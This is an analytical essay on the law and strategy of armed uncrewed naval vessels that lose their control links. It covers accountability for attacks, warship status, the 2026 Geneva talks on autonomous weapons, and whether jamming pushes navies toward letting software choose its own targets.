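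Suppose an operator selects a frigate at noon for a shot at 12:10 and loses the link at 12:01. At 12:05 the frigate hauls down its flag and announces its surrender by radio. A ship that has surrendered is no longer a lawful target. The commander hears the message but cannot relay it to the USV, which still has a valid order to fire.

In the Lieber Institute's *Vessels of War* (2024), the US Navy lawyers Lena Whitehead and Aaron Waldo cite the Pentagon's law of war manual for the principle that people, not weapons, have obligations under the law of war. They don't discuss lost links, but their principle implies that the USV breaks no law by firing. The commander at 12:05 also breaks no law simply by failing to do something impossible. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which the United States has joined, defines feasible precautions in its protocol on incendiary weapons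 as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances.

This reasoning is sound for a missile already in flight. Nobody thinks a navy breaks the law because it can't call back a shell. The reasoning is less convincing for a missile still in its tube, because the navy chose in advance to let the launch go ahead without a link. It could have required a final confirmation at 12:09, or cut the approval from ten minutes to two. An inquiry would probably spend more time on what the commander knew at noon about the risk of jamming than on the surrender.

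The limit proposed in *From technology to law* would not help the frigate, because the missile would launch 51 minutes before the hour ran out. The International Committee of the Red Cross would go further, and since 2021 has called for rules on autonomous weapons that ensure human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". Applied strictly, such rules would require a USV to hold fire as soon as its link fails, so an enemy could stop any attack by jamming the link.

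Under the American handbook, "military commanders and military personnel" must conduct both the "direction and execution" of belligerent acts at sea, whatever the platform. If execution means triggering the launch, nobody executes the shot at 12:10. If it includes programming a delayed launch, the operator executed it at noon, much as a sailor who sets a time fuse is responsible for the explosion. The second reading seems more natural.

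But it is hard to apply to a new ship that the software finds at 12:15, because no person has directed an attack on that ship. An American navy lawyer would have to argue that switching on the weapon, with limits on its targets, counts as directing every attack it then makes. Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons with senior approval, so the Pentagon presumably accepts some version of that argument.

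The commander can still try to protect the frigate after 12:05. It takes seconds to radio the frigate and tell its crew to move away or take to the boats. A nearby helicopter might get close enough to reach the USV by direct radio, and another warship might be able to shoot the missile down. Warning the frigate reveals that an attack is coming and may lead to the loss of the USV. But the frigate has already surrendered, so the military reason for staying silent is weak, and doing nothing would be much harder to excuse than a failed attempt to help.

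Designers could also have the software hold fire if the target changes in certain ways after the attack is approved, for example if it stops and lowers boats. The software would only need to detect the change, not recognise it as a surrender. This would protect some ships that were surrendering or rescuing people, but not one that surrendered by radio and kept moving. An enemy who discovered the rule could also avoid attack by stopping and lowering a boat whenever a USV was near.

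### Who is allowed to attack

The right to attack at sea traditionally belongs to warships. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that

- belongs to a state's armed forces
- carries marks showing its nationality
- is under the command of a commissioned officer on the service list
- has a crew under regular armed forces discipline.

The United States hasn't joined that convention, but it belongs to a 1958 treaty with nearly the same definition.

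The definition of a warship grew out of the effort to end privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. European powers abolished the practice among themselves in 1856. The requirements for officers and naval discipline were meant to ensure that whoever used force at sea answered to a state.

Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law and co-author of the Newport Manual, takes the traditional view that only warships may attack, search or capture other ships. Refusing warship status to uncrewed vessels would therefore bar them from attacking, he points out in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. *From technology to law* suggests a way round this, which is to treat the vessel as a weapon, like a torpedo, that the state may use to attack without the vessel having any rights of its own. But a weapon has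 no right of innocent passage, the right of ships to cross another country's coastal waters peacefully, so a missile-carrying uncrewed vessel might have to take a longer route.

Lawyers disagree about whether a warship's crew must be on board. The U.S. Navy handbook has the most permissive official text, which *From technology to law* quotes: "Warships may be remotely commanded, crewed, and operated." The Newport Manual takes the same position. Heintschel von Heinegg argues that the history of the definition of a warship shows discipline to be the essential requirement, and a sailor at a console ashore is under the same discipline as one at sea.

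*From technology to law* accepts that an officer ashore can command a vessel but argues that "manned by a crew" means people aboard. By its reasoning, a few sailors who only work the guns would meet that requirement. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, also thought it unlikely that uncrewed systems could be warships. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, a commentary on the website of the Chinese research group SCSPI, treats the American position as an attempt by the United States to make law on its own. Heintschel von Heinegg himself reports that there is "considerable opposition" among the experts updating the San Remo Manual to including some uncrewed systems.

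The wording of Article 29 supports the critics a little, since "manned" in 1982 surely meant people aboard. But its purpose supports the Americans, because the drafters wanted to keep pirates and profiteers from waging war, and an uncrewed navy ship under an officer's orders doesn't revive that problem. State practice may settle the question, but there is little so far. Ukraine doesn't seem to have designated its sea drones as warships, and Australia puts uncrewed craft in the broader category of "naval vessels".

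Whitehead and Waldo think the whole argument is misdirected because the definition was never a separate legal condition for attacking. They see it as a convenient description of how states once kept control over violence at sea. They argue, for example, that launching missiles from a container on a supply ship with a civilian captain would be lawful if members of the armed forces controlled the launch from elsewhere. This is a minority position, and they have an obvious professional interest in it, but it would make the remote magazine much easier to defend in court.

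Under almost all of these views, it matters who operates the vessel. A company's employees may steer an unarmed USV for a navy, but if one of them directed an attack, that would break the handbook's rule that military personnel must direct and execute attacks. Who fired the missiles from the Saildrone Surveyor in 2026 has been kept secret, which leaves a legal question open as well as a technical one.

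### Does command survive a lost link?

Under the 2025 Newport Manual, an officer ashore or on another ship can command a vessel that "operates independently of human decision-making", according to Kraska. A broken link therefore presumably doesn't end command legally, even though an officer whose radio has failed can't command the ship in practice.

*From technology to law*, by contrast, rejects warship status for a vessel whose software makes the decisions by itself, because software can't hold an officer's commission. On this reasoning, a USV that normally waits for its operator but selects its own targets when cut off would stop being under command whenever the link dropped.

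Command is better understood as an appointment that lasts until someone relieves the officer. On this reading, an officer remains in command of an uncrewed ship when the link drops, just as a captain remains in command while asleep. If warship status depended on a live link, it would lapse briefly many times a day, and a foreign coastguard would have no way to know whether a ship it met was a warship at that moment.

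Losing the commanding officer is more serious. Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), in *The Warship's Remote Operator*, ask who the captain of a remotely operated American vessel is. If a missile sinks the destroyer and kills that officer, the USV has no commanding officer. The next in rank takes over automatically on a crewed ship, but a successor named in advance for a USV would legally be in command before they could send it an order.

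Whether an uncrewed ship still counts as a warship when its link is lost does not by itself determine whether its attacks are lawful. A warship under valid command can still make an unlawful attack, and the duties to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take precautions apply however the ship is classified.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

In November 2026, member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. The convention regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members act by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

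Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. The talks would have built on a "set of elements" that an expert group had agreed in September. The proposal contained no specific bans or limits.

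Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The governments did agree on 21 November to start developing international rules, and The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text.

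Governments have not decided whether that text will be binding, and the decision creates no new duty for a navy whose USV loses contact. The text's definition of an autonomous weapon could determine which USVs the rules cover. If the definition depends on how a vessel works with its link intact, the rules might not cover a USV that waits for an operator to choose a target, even if its software chooses targets after the link fails. The same USV would be covered if the definition includes every mode the designers built in.

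A new protocol would bind only the states that joined it. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

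## Do unreliable links push navies to let vessels fire on their own?

People who expect armed vessels to start choosing their own targets often reason like this:

1. In a war, the enemy will cut or jam the links to uncrewed vessels.
2. A vessel that has to hold fire without a link is then useless.
3. Navies will therefore give their vessels delegated engagement authority, so that software can select and attack targets within set limits.

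The retired American general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan make the fullest case that unreliable links push militaries towards autonomy, in QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a repost of their *Foreign Affairs* essay. They write that Ukrainian operators now routinely launch drones knowing that jamming will hit the control link within minutes, and that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS call the continuous link the one critical weakness that today's drones and USVs share, and say most of them become useless without it. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* calls fully autonomous weapons "necessary" for defending Taiwan where communications are impossible.

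Some critics object more to vessels firing on their own than to the prediction that unreliable links will push navies to allow it. Senator Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill people and so easier to go to war. He may be right, but navies could still let vessels fire without human approval.

### Will the links fail?

The argument's first step, that links are unreliable, is convincing near a hostile coast but less so in mid-ocean. Russian jamming slowed Starlink near Kharkiv in 2024, and the US Navy lost contact with two dozen boats in 2025 with no enemy involved. But most of the evidence for constant jamming comes from small drones on a land front, where the jammer may be only a few kilometres from the receiver. A ship in the middle of the Pacific is usually out of reach of such jammers, though its satellites may not be. Even when jamming stops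 video, a short order can often get through.

The best example in the essay by Petraeus and Flanagan partly contradicts their argument. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only uncrewed systems, reportedly the first such offensive. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defenders while drones watched and bombed from above. People in separate places controlled all of it remotely, using shared video. According to QOSHE, the brigade lost no machines to Russian jamming because it planned carefully and kept its communications disciplined. The attack shows that remote control can work in one of the most heavily jammed places on Earth, but it was a single attack at a time the brigade chose, so it doesn't show that links would last through weeks of fighting.

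### Is a vessel that holds fire useless?

The cost of holding fire depends on how long the target will wait. Suppose the link is down for a share *q* of the time, and outages last *m* minutes on average and end at random. Suppose also that the vessel can still make use of an opportunity *W* minutes after it arises. It misses the opportunity only if the link is down at the start and stays down throughout, which has a probability of

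*P = q* × e^(−*W*/*m*)

The table assumes a bad link that is down 30 per cent of the time. The values of *W* come from the earlier examples.

| Opportunity | *W* | Missed if outages average 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a fast missile | 12 seconds | 25% | 29% | 30% |
| Attacking a frigate the vessel has lost sight of | 4 minutes | 0.5% | 20% | 28% |
| Attacking a frigate the vessel is still tracking | 30 minutes | under 0.1% | 1.5% | 18% |

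A vessel that misses 20 per cent of its chances to fire is still useful. If outages are short and the radar is good, holding fire during an outage makes almost no difference against ships. But the formula assumes that outages end at random, so it is too optimistic about a determined enemy, who can keep jamming for the whole battle. The vessel would then miss nearly every chance it had while in range of the jammer.

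A vessel that isn't firing can still draw missiles away from crewed ships, or carry its own missiles to a place where a link works. Delegated authority would do little for a vessel used as a remote magazine, because it loses its target data along with its orders when the link fails. The second step is therefore strongest for a vessel that searches for targets alone, close to an enemy who can jam it for hours.

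### Defence against missiles

The second step is nearly true for self-defence, because a USV that holds fire when a missile approaches may be sunk within minutes. But a fast missile can leave an operator too little time to respond even with a perfect link, so if a navy lets a USV's defensive gun fire by itself, that is weak evidence that unreliable links pushed it to do so.

The link matters more against slower missiles and propeller drones, because they give an operator time to respond. Without a link, the navy must choose between letting the software shoot and leaving the vessel undefended.

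Automatic fire may also save 300 sailors on a destroyer but only a hull and some missiles on a USV, and in either case a mistake could kill the crew of a friendly helicopter. A navy could reasonably accept a greater risk of losing the USV. For example, it could let the USV's gun fire only at objects moving faster than any helicopter and use decoys against everything else. It would then lose some vessels, mostly to slow drones.

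### Reaching a target and choosing one

Much of the autonomy that jamming has encouraged in Ukraine helps a weapon reach a target that a person has already chosen.

The clearest case is homing by machine vision. In a typical design, the pilot marks a vehicle in the video while the link still works. Software on the drone stores that part of the image, looks for the same pattern in each new frame and steers to keep it centred. If jamming cuts the link on the final approach, the drone carries on. At 100 km/h the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, so the software is acting on a choice the pilot made only seconds earlier.

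Explosive boats could benefit even more. A boat at 30 knots takes 65 seconds to cover its last kilometre, and a ship at 20 knots moves about 670 metres in that time. If the boat lost its link at the start of that kilometre and kept heading for the ship's old position, it would miss by several ship lengths. With a tracker, it could still hit the ship its operator had picked.

The distinction between tracking the operator's target and selecting a new one is harder to draw when the tracker loses its target behind smoke or spray. Software that searches only for the stored pattern is still tracking the operator's target. If it instead switches to a general ship detector and steers for the nearest hull, it has selected a new one. The two versions may differ by a few lines of code, and an outside observer could not tell which one had hit the ship.

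Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, also used software mainly to reach targets. Yamada and Schaefer (2025) write in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* that operators tasked and launched more than a hundred drones. The software handled navigation and timing and kept the drones out of each other's way.

The Israeli Harpy drone needs no link after launch. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on one that matches its library, so the software chooses which radar to attack. Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force Secretary, named it as an example of a weapon that would be important in future conflicts, according to Maritime Magazines' *Reagan National Defense Forum Highlights Uncrewed Maritime Systems*. Israel has had the Harpy since the 1990s, so the technology for choosing one narrow kind of target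 without a link is old, but warships are harder to single out by their radars.

It is less clear how far Ukraine and Russia have gone beyond homing. Petraeus and Flanagan put the number of drones with AI-assisted targeting in the thousands, among millions under remote control. Bondar and Mande write that target recognition is already routine in Ukraine but that nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone. They think Russia's V2U has come closest. Later in the paper, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement unless they mean something narrower by that phrase.

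### What else a navy could do

The third step of the argument also assumes that navies have no better answer to a lost link than delegation.

The simplest alternative is to hold fire and accept the missed chances in the table above. A navy with many vessels and other ways to attack may be able to tolerate them. They matter most in the first hours of an invasion, when an hour's delay could let a landing fleet through.

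A crewed ship or aircraft can stay close enough to a USV for direct radio, which is much harder to jam than a long satellite link. But a USV on its own can go where a navy wouldn't risk sailors, and much of that advantage is lost if a destroyer has to stay within 18 nautical miles of it. Staying that close also conflicts with the US Navy's intention, reported in GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), to move away from closely knit battle groups towards more dispersed operations. An aircraft at 10,000 metres covers about 160 times the area a destroyer does, but it has to refuel and an enemy can shoot it down.

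Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute argues against teaming crewed and uncrewed forces. He concluded from recent wargames that such teams "suboptimise both the manned and unmanned components" (Fabey, 2026, *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*). A submarine or stealth aircraft stays hidden only if its uncrewed partner is equally hard to detect. A partner that stealthy, with enough range, would cost too much to buy in large numbers or to risk losing. Clark accepts, however, that a medium-sized USV could carry extra missiles for a carrier group.

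In the public summary, Clark's case for sending uncrewed vessels out without crewed escorts concerns stealth and cost. Without escorts, more vessels would depend on long links, but they could still wait for orders from a person ashore, so the case isn't evidence for letting them choose targets. The full report was due in the third quarter of 2026.

Navies can also approve targets before contact is lost. This works well for a port, or for a frigate that the vessel can keep tracking. But approval for a moving ship can be out of date within minutes. The commander also has to know the target in advance, so the vessel can't use this method against an enemy ship that nobody had found when the link failed.

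Some proposals for setting limits in advance go further. Petraeus and Flanagan imagine a commander who lets software attack enemy armoured vehicles moving through a defined corridor but requires human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The restriction is sensible, but no person has picked the individual vehicles. A naval version, such as "any enemy landing ship in this strait until 18:00", would also leave the choice of target to software and, under American policy, would need senior review. If such an order is called "pre-authorised", readers could easily miss that no person chose the specific target.

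Another answer is to put a crew aboard. If the radio failed, a few sailors could identify the target and fire, and they could also repair the radio. But this would put people in danger again, and the ship would need cabins, galleys and lifeboats. Captain Matt Lewis, who manages the US Navy's uncrewed maritime programmes, said in 2025 that carrying people creates "a lot of other requirements and cost and complications". Knott and Koziol (2026) quote him in *Australia doesn’t need to lead world on ‘drone ships’, government says*, an article about Australia, which chose to use crews.

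In February 2024 Australia announced six large "optionally crewed" ships. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said they could operate uncrewed but that "it is the intention of the Royal Australian Navy to crew these vessels" (Australian Department of Defence, *Press conference, Sydney*, 2024). Each was to have 32 vertical launch cells and the Aegis combat system that Australia's destroyers use. A ship armed like that is close to a frigate, and a navy would have many reasons to want people aboard. Marles gave no reason when he announced the plan, so Australia's choice is poor evidence that its navy distrusted remote firing.

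The ships may never be built. Australia meant to follow an American programme for large vessels, but the US Navy dropped it in 2025, according to Defence Connect's *Another one bites the dust*. In July 2026 the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, said Australia was "absolutely not" abandoning its own programme, and mentioned the United States, Britain or a third country as possible partners. The opposition wants the government to reconsider the need for a crew. Britain plans a missile barge, the Type 91, with a minimal crew or no permanent one, but Jennifer Parker, a former Australian naval officer, fears the British concept is "unlikely to work". Construction won't start before the mid-2030s, so Conroy has time to wait.

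Lawfare reports that two American "uncrewed" prototypes, *Ranger* and *Mariner*, also each had a civilian master mariner on the bridge. The mariner could keep the ship safe if the link was lost but, under the Navy's handbook, could not lawfully order an attack. The Navy would need at least one officer aboard to do that.

The last alternative is to improve the link. Protected satellites, relay aircraft and a second network all help, but their cost is easier to justify for a large missile ship than for a speedboat. The Belfer Center notes that Ukrainian drone crews have gone back to guiding some drones by wire because a radio jammer can't affect a cable. Submarines have long guided torpedoes the same way. A thin fibre trailing behind a small USV could carry video and orders over perhaps a few tens of kilometres, as long as no propeller cut it. That would be useful for attacking a harbour from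 a mother ship, but not for controlling a vessel across an ocean.

For attacks on ships, repairing links quickly may matter more than preventing every interruption. In the earlier table, cutting the average outage from an hour to ten minutes reduces missed attacks on a tracked frigate from 18 per cent to 1.5 per cent, even if the link is still down 30 per cent of the time.

### Submarines out of contact

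Navies have long trusted submarine crews to attack while out of contact. A submarine captain sails with standing orders and rules of engagement, may send no messages for weeks, and can sink a ship without asking for further permission. If that is acceptable, it may seem odd to require a USV to get remote authorisation before it fires.

In what armies and navies call command by intent, the commander explains the aim and the limits, and subordinates work out the rest. Corbett applies the phrase to machines with degraded communications in the Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026). Kristenson, in *The Ghost Armada Problem*, proposes a layered version for uncrewed fleets. Each vessel would navigate, protect itself and carry out tightly limited tasks. A nearby crewed ship or forward command post would make decisions with more serious consequences, and headquarters ashore would assign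 new tasks when the network allowed. Commanders would set all these limits before communications failed.

The same article explains much of what the submarine comparison leaves out. Sailors compare a radio signal with one they heard the night before, notice bad weather or a fishing fleet that isn't where it usually is, and decide which reports to believe. If a navy removes the crew, engineers have to build systems to do all of this.

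The article's example is from the 1991 Gulf War, when the British destroyer *Gloucester* detected a contact on much the same track as returning American A-6 aircraft. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley had 90 seconds to decide whether it was an A-6, and correctly judged that it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile. He later found it hard to explain how he had known. With hindsight, a programmer could write a rule for this case, but a crew can react to cases that no rule covers.

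Isolation can be dangerous even with people aboard, because a crew can also be wrong. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which was out of contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo and another officer aboard, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Historians disagree about how close the crew came to firing. The episode also shows the value of having a second person aboard who can object.

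The comparison fails in other ways:

- A submarine can usually still receive. Its headquarters broadcasts at set times, so a ceasefire order may reach a captain who hasn't transmitted for a month. A USV under jamming may hear nothing.
- The captain normally chooses when to be silent. An enemy can choose when to silence the USV, perhaps just as a ferry is passing.
- Two submarine captains with the same orders may judge a situation differently. A hundred USVs with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, possibly within the same minute.
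- A court can try a captain. After a USV's mistake, investigators would have to divide the blame among a commander, an operator and a programmer.

Submarine practice supports giving an uncrewed vessel orders in advance in case it loses contact, but it offers much less support for trusting the vessel to recognise when those orders no longer fit the situation.

### The enemy's choice

The enemy can decide whether to jam, and the vessel's rule affects whether jamming is worth the effort.

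| | Enemy doesn't jam | Enemy jams |
|---|---|---|
| **Vessel holds fire without a link** | The operator decides whether to attack | No attack; the enemy ship gets past |
| **Vessel's software may choose targets without a link** | The operator decides whether to attack | The software may hit the enemy ship, a neutral ship or one that has surrendered |

The two rules give the same result as long as the link works. Under the first rule, an enemy with a frigate to protect has a strong reason to jam the link, because a jammer costs far less than a frigate. But a strong jamming transmitter reveals its position, so other forces can attack it.

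Under the second rule, jamming no longer makes the frigate safe. An enemy who knew this might leave the link alone, so a human would make the decision. Giving software firing authority could therefore make it less likely that the software would use it. This deterrent works only if the enemy knows about the rule and believes it, but navies have good reasons to keep their settings secret. The enemy may also be jamming for other reasons, such as to blind nearby aircraft or drones, and would then trigger the vessel's permission to fire unintentionally.

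The second rule can also reward jamming, if the enemy wants to provoke an incident with a neutral ship.

Whether delegation is worth the risk depends on how often the software is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that it hits the right ship and *V* the military value of doing so. Let *r* be the chance that it attacks a wrong one and *H* the harm that would do. Delegation beats holding fire when

*p × V* > *r × H*

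If *p* is 50 per cent and hitting a ferry is ten times as bad as hitting the frigate is good, *r* has to stay below 5 per cent.

A stationary USV with a detection range of 12 nautical miles would detect about 86 ships a day in the busy strait of the earlier examples, which has one ship per 100 square nautical miles, travelling at 15 knots. In open ocean, with one ship per 5,000 square nautical miles, it would detect about two. If the software mistakes one innocent ship in a hundred for a target, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in a day is about 58 per cent in the strait and 2 per cent in open ocean. Delegation therefore passes the test in open ocean but fails it badly in the strait. If a ferry counts for fifty frigates instead of ten, *r* has to be below 1 per cent, and delegation fails in both places.

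The error rate is a guess, and errors on similar ships wouldn't be independent, but the calculation still shows a practical difficulty for the delegation argument. Jamming is most likely in narrow waters near an enemy's coast, which usually also have the most innocent traffic, at least until the shooting starts and merchant ships leave.

A commander could reduce the danger by letting a cut-off vessel attack only targets that a human had already approved. Jamming would then protect only targets not yet approved, so the enemy would gain less from it. The commander could also let the vessel attack the jammer, but the enemy could respond by putting the jammer on a fishing boat.

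Agreements between rivals might also help. CNAS (2024) suggested that the United States and China define exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems and create ways to signal that one is out of control. A warning light or radio message would let a ferry turn away. It would also show the enemy that its jamming had worked, so navies might use the signal in a crisis but would probably switch it off in a war.

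Even advocates of autonomy worry about escalation. Petraeus and Flanagan warn that if one side's autonomous weapons attack at machine speed, the other side's automatic defences could respond in kind, leading within minutes to an exchange that no commander had authorised. The Belfer Center thinks American autonomous weapons will probably lead China to build more of its own. Both predictions rest on little data. Neither side has used uncrewed vessels widely enough for researchers to draw conclusions about escalation, according to an essay published by CIMSEC, an American centre for maritime security.

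### What the makers offer

The most direct evidence for a push comes from companies that sell the boats. At the Sea-Air-Space trade show in 2026, several told the Daily Caller News Foundation that their vessels could operate without human interaction if an enemy jammed them. Loiselle, the adviser to Scientific Systems, suggested sending out a thousand Venoms and giving each "a 1-square-mile block to patrol".

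Together those blocks would cover about 755 square nautical miles. In the busy strait, seven or eight ships would be inside them at any moment. Loiselle didn't combine the thousand boats with the separate idea of attacking anything that enters a fenced area, and boats on patrol could watch without attacking.

The makers' statements show that the option is on sale, but that doesn't mean navies want it. The US Navy hadn't bought a Venom at the time.

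A shortage of operators, like jamming, may push navies to let vessels fire on their own. Scientific Systems told the Daily Caller News Foundation that its real innovation was software that lets one person manage several boats. Bondar and Mande write that a single small attack drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides on the strike. At that rate, a thousand boats would need 3,000 to 6,000 people, enough to crew ten to twenty destroyers. A perfect link wouldn't change that number, so if navies delegate more decisions to software, it will be hard to tell how much unreliable links contributed.

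The Pentagon is seeking far more money for autonomy in general. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the 2027 budget request includes roughly $54 billion for it, according to CSIS. That money would cover many kinds of drones and software, and the total doesn't show who would choose the targets.

### What navies have said and done

The US Navy's public position on this has changed little since it began planning armed uncrewed ships. Larter (2019), in *US Navy moves toward unleashing killer robot ships on the world’s oceans*, reported a plan by Rear Admiral Ron Boxall, then director of surface warfare, to build lethal uncrewed ships to counter China. The plan was less alarming than the headline, since crewed command centres were to keep human decision-makers "in the loop" and the uncrewed ships would mostly sense and communicate, according to a summary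 by OODA Loop.

In March 2021 the Department of the Navy (2021) told Congress that it would field systems able to operate "with infrequent human interaction". The LUSV, the large missile ship it was then planning, was to steer itself, but a person would still have to fire every missile. Warrior Maven's *Navy LUSV drone boats to fire weapons with strike payloads* also describes the Navy as clear that a human would decide on any use of lethal force.

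Congress was also worried about having no human officers aboard large uncrewed ships to oversee them in combat. The Arms Control Association reports that the defence act for 2021 barred the Navy from putting lethal weapons on these ships until the defence secretary had met a condition.

The Navy has since dropped the large vessel (LUSV), which was the subject of its clearest public promise about who fires. Its plans now centre on medium-sized vessels, some of which may carry missiles, and it doesn't appear to have published an equivalent restriction for them. That may only reflect secrecy or an early stage of design, but the LUSV text can't be assumed to describe current policy.

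So far, there is little evidence from practice that unreliable links have pushed navies to let vessels fire on their own. No navy has acknowledged letting an uncrewed vessel choose a target after losing its link. At Digital Talon in 2023, an operator ashore made the decision, and nobody has claimed that software made it in any other known firing. *The first USV duel* (2026) reports, citing Ukrainian accounts, that in the September 2026 fight between two uncrewed boats, the Sargan drone "detected" the Russian boat and destroyed it with gunfire. That wording could describe either a gunner at a screen or a machine acting alone. Ukraine hasn't claimed that the machine acted alone, which would have been a much bigger announcement.

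Ukraine is the most informative case, because it has lost links more often than any other country using armed boats, is fighting for survival and changes its drone software every two weeks. If lost links alone were enough to make a military let weapons choose targets, Ukraine should have done so first. Instead, it has mostly adopted software that helps a weapon reach a target a person has already chosen, and has looked for better links. Russia may be less cautious, and both countries would have reasons to hide a weapon that chose its own targets.

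The Belfer Center favours such weapons, but around the end of 2024 it judged that the fully autonomous ones it had in mind for Taiwan were at least five years away. It also thought the risk of escalation would make the United States unlikely to use them against a Chinese blockade, which it considers China's most likely strategy. In its view, policymakers would probably limit autonomous systems to gathering intelligence and laying advanced smart mines. An invasion would put far more pressure on policymakers to let the vessels fire.
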